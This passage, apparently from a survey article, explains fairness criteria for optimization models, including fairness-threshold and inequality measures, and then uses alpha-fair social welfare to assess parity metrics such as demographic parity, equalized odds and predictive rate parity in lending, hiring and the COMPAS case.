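Cookson and Alan Williams also suggested the reverse of the rule that Hooker and Williams developed: maximize the total while people are close together, and help the worse off once the gap becomes too wide. Chen and Hooker extended this fairness-threshold function to n people:

W(u) = nΔ + Σ min(uᵢ − Δ, u_min)

This amounts to adding up everyone's utility after cutting off any part that is more than Δ above the lowest utility. With Δ = 3, the distributions (5, 5), (4, 8) and (4, 10) score 10, 11 and 11. The second beats the first because its total is higher, even though the better-off person's eighth unit doesn't count. The third scores the same as the second because its two additional units are also above the cut-off.

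Here a larger Δ means less concern for fairness. When Δ = 0 only the lowest utility counts, and when Δ is very large the function is utilitarian. The three-patient hospital treats patients 1 and 2 when Δ is between 1 and 6, and patients 2 and 3 when Δ is above 6.

The function needs only a linear program. One way to write it is to maximize v₁ + … + vₙ subject to

vᵢ ≤ uᵢ, vᵢ ≤ w + Δ and w ≤ uᵢ, for every person i

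Maximizing pushes each vᵢ up to the lower of its two limits, which is the amount that counts. The Hooker–Williams function takes the higher of two amounts, so its model needs yes-or-no variables to determine which one applies. In the 2021 preprint, Chen and Hooker use a slightly different model in which vᵢ can't exceed uᵢ − Δ and can't be negative. Together, these limits would exclude any plan that leaves someone with less than Δ. Allowing vᵢ to be negative avoids this problem.

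Chen and Hooker prove that the fairness-threshold function satisfies the Pigou–Dalton condition. They also write in the preprint that the threshold functions avoid alpha fairness's anomaly, but only the Hooker–Williams function does. With Δ = 3, the fairness-threshold function gives both (4, 4) and (2.5, 100) a score of 8, and replacing the 100 with any larger number doesn't change the score.

### Measuring and capping inequality

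Some modellers measure inequality directly. The Gini coefficient adds up the differences between all pairs of people and divides by an amount proportional to the average utility:

G(u) = Σᵢ Σⱼ |uᵢ − uⱼ| / (2n²ū)

where ū is the average. Minimizing it is a linear program if the other constraints are linear, because the modeller can rescale the variables so that the average is 1.

Chen and Hooker object that such measures ignore how well off people are. The Gini coefficient is zero whether everyone has 1 year or everyone has 10. The measures also fail to distinguish extremes at the bottom from extremes at the top. The distributions (1, 4, 4) and (2, 2, 5) have the same total and the same Gini coefficient, about 0.22, although one person is worse off than the rest in the first and better off than the rest in the second. Their standard deviations are also equal, because the distributions are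 mirror images around an average of 3. The McLoone index does distinguish them. It divides the total utility of everyone at or below the median by what that total would be if they were all at the median, which gives 0.75 for the first distribution and 1 for the second.

*Fair allocation strategies for opioid settlements* studies how to divide settlement money among counties. It rejects the Gini coefficient because equal utilities are not the goal and would not persuade every county to sign. It uses alpha fairness to compare its own fairness measures with general ones.

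A modeller can also cap inequality, which leads to the two or three levels of utility mentioned earlier. Hooker and colleagues proved this for caps on the Gini coefficient and on the range, the difference between the highest and lowest utilities, when a limited resource produces the utility. Suppose a unit of utility takes 1 unit of the resource for the first person, 2 for the second and 7 for the third, and the range may not exceed 10. With 20 units of the resource, the best solution is (10, 5, 0). The first person reaches the cap, the second gets the remaining resource, and the third gets nothing. With 50 units, the best solution is (12, 12, 2), because once the first two are 10 ahead of the third, they can gain more only if the third does too.

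Hooker and colleagues suggest that this may partly explain why many societies have two or three main classes. That is speculative, since the mathematics describes a planner who maximizes total utility under a cap, and class structures did not arise that way. In *The Structure of Fair Solutions*, Elçi, Hooker and Zhang extend this kind of analysis to alpha fairness, Kalai–Smorodinsky bargaining and the threshold functions, and consider whether each criterion encourages people to cooperate or compete.

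### Newer measures

Sundar, Deka and Bent (2025) offer another single-parameter method in *A Parametric, second-order cone representable model of fairness for decision-making problems*. The total utility of n people is at most √n times the square root of the sum of their squared utilities, and it reaches that maximum only when everyone has the same utility. The method's parameter, ε, sets how close the total must come to the maximum. This adds one second-order cone constraint to a model, which solvers handle well. Sundar and colleagues tried the method on a damaged power transmission network.

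The method is convenient, but it is another form of cap on inequality. For both (1, 4, 4) and (2, 2, 5), the total is 9 and the maximum is about 9.95, so no value of ε can accept one and reject the other.

Tsang and Shehadeh (2025), in *A Unified Framework for Analyzing and Optimizing a Class of Convex Fairness Measures*, bring many inequality measures into one family. Each basic measure is a weighted sum of people's utilities, sorted from lowest to highest. For example, with three people, the differences between all pairs add up to twice the highest utility minus twice the lowest, so the weights are −2, 0 and 2. Tsang and Shehadeh show that every other measure in the family is the worst case over a set of such weightings, so a modeller can use one general method to optimize any of them.

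The choice of measure matters more for larger groups. The supplement to *A Unified Framework* lists common measures based on deviations and shows that they are equivalent for two people, apart from a constant factor, but that only some remain equivalent for larger groups. The modeller must still choose a weight for the measure or a limit on it, which was the difficulty with the weighted sum.

### Choosing a criterion

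Chen and Hooker say there is no single best way to formulate fairness, because the word covers a collection of concepts, many of them vague. They base their advice on each criterion's mathematical properties and the kind of problem it seems to fit. The table summarizes that advice and adds the result of applying each criterion to the three-patient hospital.

| Criterion | Where it fits, according to the *Guide* | Patients treated |
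|---|---|---|
| Gini coefficient | Equality is the only aim | 1 alone |
| Maximin | Fairness need not be balanced against total welfare | 1, with or without 2 |
| Leximax | The same, but everyone who is badly off should count | 1 and 2 |
| Alpha fairness | The modeller wants to adjust the balance continuously, as in engineering | 2 and 3 if α < 1; 1 and 2 if α > 1 |
| Kalai–Smorodinsky | Negotiations over wages or prices | None |
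| Utility threshold | Fairness comes first, but not at any cost, as in health care | 3 if Δ < 8, 1 if Δ > 8; 2 for certain only if Δ < 6 |
| Utility threshold with leximax | The same, when some people can gain very little | 2 and 3 if Δ < 8; 1 and 2 if Δ > 8 |
| Fairness threshold | Efficiency comes first, but without too much inequality, as in traffic management or disaster recovery | 1 and 2 if Δ is between 1 and 6; 2 and 3 if Δ > 6 |

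## Using social welfare to judge fairness in AI decisions

Banks, employers and courts use software to predict who will repay a loan, do well in a job or commit another crime. AI researchers usually judge the fairness of the resulting decisions with parity metrics, which compare a protected group, such as an ethnic minority, with everyone else. Chen and Hooker proposed judging these decisions by their effect on social welfare instead, and later used alpha fairness to test the parity metrics.

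### Three parity metrics

Suppose a bank receives 100 loan applications from each of two groups.

| | Unprotected group | Protected group |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 100 | 100 |
| Would repay | 80 | 40 |
| Approved | 80 | 30 |
| Approved and would repay | 72 | 27 |

Demographic parity requires equal approval rates. The bank violates it by approving 80% of one group and 30% of the other.

Equalized odds requires equal approval rates across groups, both among applicants who would repay and among those who would default. In *Assessing Group Fairness with Social Welfare Optimization*, Chen, Hooker and Derek Leben, who teaches business ethics at Carnegie Mellon, use only the first requirement, also known as equality of opportunity. The bank fails this test too, because it approves 90% of the unprotected applicants who would repay (72 of 80) but only 67.5% of the protected ones (27 of 40).

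Predictive rate parity requires the same share of approved applicants to repay in each group. The bank meets this requirement because the share is 90% in both groups.

Meeting one standard can make another impossible to meet. If the bank approves 80 protected applicants to achieve demographic parity, at least half of them will default, since only 40 of that group would repay. Predictive rate parity then fails unless the bank also makes far worse loans to the other group, which has only 20 people who would default.

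### The COMPAS dispute

The best-known conflict of this kind concerns COMPAS, a program that courts use to predict whether defendants will commit new crimes. In 2016, the news organization ProPublica compared the scores of thousands of defendants in Broward County, Florida, with their arrests over the next two years. Among defendants who did not reoffend, COMPAS had rated 45% of black defendants (805 of 1,795) as higher risk, but only 23% of white defendants (349 of 1,488). The program's maker, Northpointe, replied that its ratings were equally predictive for both races. About 60% of the defendants rated higher risk went on to reoffend, whether they were black or white. ProPublica used equalized odds as its measure of fairness, while Northpointe used predictive rate parity.

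Both sides could be right about the numbers because 51% of the black defendants reoffended, compared with 39% of the white defendants. If COMPAS identifies two thirds of the future reoffenders among 100 defendants from each group, it correctly gives a higher-risk rating to 34 black defendants and 26 white defendants. If 60% of all higher-risk ratings in each group are correct, the program must also wrongly give that rating to about 23 of the 49 black defendants who will not reoffend, and 17 of the 61 white defendants who will not. These error rates are 46% and 28%, even though the program finds the same share of reoffenders in both groups.

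*ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) found an error in ProPublica's data, which put the overall rate of reoffending at 45.1% instead of 36.2%. Correcting the error changes the predictive values but has little effect on the error rates that ProPublica criticized.

The two metrics are useful to different people. A judge wants to know how far to trust a higher-risk rating, while a defendant who will not reoffend wants to know the chance of getting one by mistake. Chen, Hooker and Leben argue that choosing between such metrics requires a broader principle of justice, and they look for one in welfare economics.

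### Putting welfare into an AI system

Chen and Hooker had already argued against parity metrics in *Fairness through Social Welfare Optimization*. The metrics count approvals and rejections, but not how much each decision helps or harms anyone. They provide no principle for balancing fairness against efficiency. Using them requires deciding which groups to protect, and some also require labeling in advance which people in the training data deserved to be selected. A social welfare function, by contrast, can give priority to anyone who is badly off, whatever their group.

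A bank with a rule-based system could divide applicants into classes by their finances, use an optimization model to decide which classes should get loans, and program the answers as fixed rules. The rules could instead specify how the software sets up an optimization problem for the current applicants, for example by giving some of them priority.

With machine learning, the bank can bring in welfare after training or during it. In the first case, the system learns to predict each applicant's probability of repayment, pᵢ. The bank then chooses loan amounts dᵢ to maximize

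W(p₁d₁, …, pₙdₙ)

without lending anyone more than he or she requested or exceeding its total funds. In the second case, the system learns to make the decisions directly by minimizing its prediction error minus λ times social welfare. This brings back the weighted sum, with the familiar difficulty of justifying λ.

Chen and Hooker tried both approaches on a standard set of German credit records for 1,000 people. They trained the models on 800 records and treated the other 200 people as new applicants, with randomly generated loan requests. An ordinary prediction model approved 70% of applicants under 35 and 82% of older ones. When the bank considered welfare only after training, a utilitarian function favoured the older group, while proportional fairness (α = 1) distributed loans more evenly between the groups. When welfare was part of the training, every function they tried reduced the gap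 in approval rates once it had enough weight, though accuracy fell slightly.

The first result is less impressive than it looks. Proportional fairness maximizes the sum of log(pᵢdᵢ), and each term equals log pᵢ + log dᵢ. The bank cannot change pᵢ, so the predictions have no effect on the best plan. That plan gives everyone the same amount, up to what each person requested. The age groups come closer together because the bank ignores who is likely to repay. This does not harm borrowers in the test, because a default counts as zero utility, the same as a refusal. But Chen and Hooker call defaults devastating to home buyers.

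The version that includes welfare in training does count a wrongly approved loan as worse than a refusal. But it assigns utilities based on whether each person in the training data was a good credit risk, so it relies on the kind of labels that Chen and Hooker object to in parity metrics.

### Selecting one person at a time

The 2024 study asks which parity metrics, if any, a welfare-maximizing policy would satisfy. Each person has a baseline utility b if rejected and b + a if selected, where a is the selection benefit. (The hospital model used these letters the other way round.) Selecting someone raises alpha-fair welfare by

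((b + a)^(1−α) − b^(1−α)) / (1 − α), if α is not 1

log(b + a) − log b, if α = 1

Total welfare is a sum over individuals, so a policy that must select m people can simply choose the m with the largest increases.

Suppose there is one place and two candidates. Candidate A has a baseline of 1 and a benefit of 1. Candidate B has a baseline of 2 and a benefit of 1.5.

| α | Increase from selecting A | Increase from selecting B | Selected |
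|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.50 | B |
| 0.5 | 0.83 | 0.91 | B |
| 1 | 0.69 | 0.56 | A |

The choice switches from B to A at an α of about 0.66. When α = 1, only the proportional gain matters, which favors A because selection would double A's utility but raise B's by 75%.

The method needs positive utilities. Chen, Hooker and Leben say that if some are negative, the modeller can add a constant to everyone's. But adding a constant can change who is selected. If the modeller adds 2 to both candidates' utilities, selection raises A's from 3 to 4 (33%) and B's from 4 to 5.5 (37.5%), so B is now selected at α = 1. The modeller therefore has to justify the zero point of the scale.

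### Two groups and three scenarios

To compare groups, Chen, Hooker and Leben assume that everyone in a group has the same baseline, which is lower for the protected group. They also assume that the benefits of selection are spread evenly between a lowest and a highest value. Within each group, the people who benefit most are selected first. The best policy usually selects from both groups until the last person selected from each adds the same amount to welfare.

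The first scenario represents job interviews in which protected candidates are less likely to be hired because their qualifications are less obvious. In the second, a university considers talented but economically disadvantaged applicants, some of whom would benefit more than anyone else. The third represents mortgages that lead to eviction if the borrower cannot repay. The study considers overall selection rates of 0.25, 0.6 and 0.8. For each group, the table gives the range of benefits and the benefit to the last person selected if both groups have the same selection rate. The unprotected group comes first in each pair.

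| Scenario | Range of benefits | Rate 0.25 | Rate 0.6 | Rate 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interviews | 0.5 to 1.5; 0.2 to 1 | 1.25; 0.80 | 0.90; 0.52 | 0.70; 0.36 |
| University | 0.5 to 0.8; 0.2 to 1 | 0.73; 0.80 | 0.62; 0.52 | 0.56; 0.36 |
| Mortgages | 0.5 to 1; −0.5 to 1 | 0.88; 0.63 | 0.70; 0.10 | 0.60; −0.20 |

In the interview scenario at a rate of 0.6, the best policy achieves demographic parity when α = 0.833. A higher α favours the protected group more, so at α = 1 that group has the higher selection rate. Chen, Hooker and Leben find that α = 1, which they call something of an industrial benchmark, typically goes beyond parity. They conclude that demographic parity is often a rather modest standard of fairness when utilities are taken into account.

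That conclusion depends heavily on the baselines. At α = 1, selection depends on each person's benefit as a fraction of their baseline. In the interview scenario at a rate of 0.6, the last person selected under parity gains 0.52 in the protected group and 0.90 in the other, so the policy goes beyond parity only if the protected group's baseline is less than 58% of the other group's. If the protected group's baseline is 0.5 and the other group's is 1, parity corresponds to an α of about 0.84, close to the published figure. If the protected group's baseline is 0.75 instead, parity corresponds to an α of about 1.58, and a policy with α = 1 would select a smaller share of the protected group than of the other.

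Although rejection can greatly harm some protected applicants, parity requires a smaller α in the university scenario than in the interview scenario because total utility already includes that harm. At a rate of 0.25, the last protected applicant admitted under parity gains more than the last unprotected one, so even a utilitarian would admit a larger share of the protected group.

The mortgage scenario is the strongest evidence against using parity as a general rule. A third of the protected group would be worse off with a loan. At an approval rate of 0.8, parity would mean lending to some of them, which is not optimal for any value of α. As α rises, the protected group's approval rate approaches two thirds but never exceeds it. This result holds whatever the exact baselines are, as long as loans would harm some people and the bank can tell who they are.

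### When the other metrics add something

Equalized odds and predictive rate parity depend on who is qualified, which in the loan example means who would repay. Suppose the applicants who would repay also benefit most, so the bank approves them first. There are 120 of them, 80 in the unprotected group and 40 in the protected group.

If the bank can make only 50 loans, it must turn away some people who would repay. To satisfy equalized odds, it must make about 33 loans to the unprotected group and 17 to the protected group, which approves about 42% of the qualified applicants in each. Any split satisfies predictive rate parity, because everyone approved will repay. With 120 loans, the bank can satisfy both metrics simply by being accurate, approving everyone who would repay and nobody else.

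With 150 loans, equalized odds still requires only that everyone who would repay gets a loan. Predictive rate parity now has the strange effect of requiring the bank to approve all 100 unprotected applicants, including the 20 who would default, but only 50 protected applicants, so that 80% of the borrowers in each group repay. With 160 loans, no split satisfies predictive rate parity.

Equalized odds therefore requires something beyond accuracy when there are fewer places than qualified people, while predictive rate parity does so only when there are more places than qualified people. When places are scarce, alpha fairness can justify equalized odds at a lower α than demographic parity, because equalized odds allows a lower selection rate for a group with fewer qualified members. Chen, Hooker and Leben conclude that predictive rate parity has limited use.

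This reasoning assumes that organizations select the most suitable people first. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) shows that predictive rate parity can give a decision maker a reason to select less suitable people instead. For example, suppose 80% of a group would repay a loan, but the lender has to match a repayment rate of 70% among the people it lends to in that group. If the lender chooses the best applicants first, the rate never falls below 80%, so the lender has to pass over some of them for applicants who are less likely to repay.

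Chen, Hooker and Leben argue that if everyone in a group has the same baseline, the people who benefit most also add most to welfare, so any alpha-fair policy selects them first. But people in the same group can have different baselines. If candidates A and B belonged to one group, a policy with α = 1 would select A even though B benefits more.

### Where the numbers come from

The benefits in the three scenarios are invented, and real benefits are unlikely to be spread evenly. Chen, Hooker and Leben concede that other distributions would be more realistic, but say they lead to basically the same qualitative results. The rule of selecting whoever adds most to welfare works for any distribution, but a figure such as 0.833 is specific to the assumed distribution because it depends on how much the last person selected from each group would gain.

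Hooker and his coauthors say they are not defending alpha fairness, only working out what follows from a criterion that others have defended for over 70 years. That is a reasonable limit for one study, but it leaves the choice of α open. Someone who wants demographic parity can choose α = 0.833, and someone who wants more than parity can choose 1. The method doesn't resolve this disagreement, but both sides can use it to see which benefits, baselines and value of α their preferred policy requires.

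The model also leaves out some people the decision affects, such as the possible victims of a released defendant, because it counts only those who might be selected. It also takes the pool of candidates as given. Rosenfeld and Xu (2025), in *Welfare as a Guiding Principle for Machine Learning*, point out that demographic parity in school admissions may achieve little if members of a minority do not apply. A welfare model with a fixed pool has the same limitation. Rosenfeld and Xu want social welfare to be a core principle of machine learning, but the objections they list include the need to measure and compare different people's utilities.

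### The case for parity metrics

Parity metrics do not require estimating how much a decision benefits each person. An auditor can check demographic parity in lending by comparing approval rates across groups. Equalized odds is harder to check, because a bank does not find out whether the people it rejected would have repaid.

The law may also leave little choice. A common test for disparate impact is the "80% rule", which *Algorithmic Fairness* (2025) defines as requiring the protected group's selection rate to be at least 80% of the other group's. In the loan example, the ratio is 30 to 80, or 37.5%, so the bank fails the test. Manhattan Institute's *Fairness in AI Decisions About People* suggests that in most cases AI systems might just need to follow local rules such as civil rights law. A welfare model can include such a rule as a constraint, so the bank maximizes welfare among the plans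 that pass the legal test. In the mortgage scenario, however, a strict parity rule would still lead to harmful loans at a rate of 0.8.

*Trade-offs Between Individual and Group Fairness in Machine Learning* (2026) notes that strict group parity often requires treating similar individuals differently. An alpha-fair policy has the same problem if it uses a group's average baseline for each of its members. Such a policy would give a well-off member of the protected group priority over a poorer applicant from outside it. Measuring each person's baseline would avoid this but would require far more information.

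Equal rates do not guarantee that anyone is better off, either. Lily Hu and Yiling Chen (2020) proved that a stricter parity requirement does not necessarily improve outcomes for the disadvantaged group. *Fairness vs Performance* (2026) points out that metrics based on counts of correct and incorrect decisions implicitly assume that a positive decision is equally good or bad for qualified and unqualified people. This assumption fails when, for example, an unqualified borrower gets a mortgage and is later evicted.

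### Choosing after seeing the trade-offs

Some recent work avoids fixing the balance between fairness and efficiency in advance. *Fairness in Limited Resources Settings* (2026) measures how much is lost by imposing different fairness definitions when there is not enough for everyone. In *First-See-Then-Design*, Gupta, Kalampalikis and colleagues (2026) calculate the trade-offs first and leave the choice to the people involved. They score each policy on its value to the decision maker, such as a bank's profit, and separately on how it distributes utility between groups. The first score includes the bank's interests, which Chen and Hooker left out for simplicity.

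On the German credit data, Gupta and colleagues found that policies with the best trade-offs between accuracy and equality of opportunity were often poor choices when judged by utilities. The amount of utility the bank lost also depended on how fairness was defined. With separate cut-offs for each group, a policy that gave priority to the worse-off group could keep about 98% of the bank's maximum utility. Making the groups' utilities equal left the bank with less than 75%. Gupta and colleagues do not regard parity metrics as flawed, and their method reproduces some of them under particular assumptions about utility.

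They also tested policies that approve applicants by lottery, giving better odds to those with higher scores. Using a dataset from the lender Home Credit and applying the same rule to both groups, they measured how much of the range between the worst and ideal outcomes the available policies covered. Allowing lotteries raised this share from 1% to 30% when the aim was equality between groups, but left it at 85% when the aim was to help the worse-off group.

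Gupta and colleagues also had to assume utilities. They argue that the pattern of trade-offs depends less on their exact values than on whether the decision maker and the applicants benefit from the same outcomes and how the decision maker's gain from a good decision compares with its loss from a bad one.
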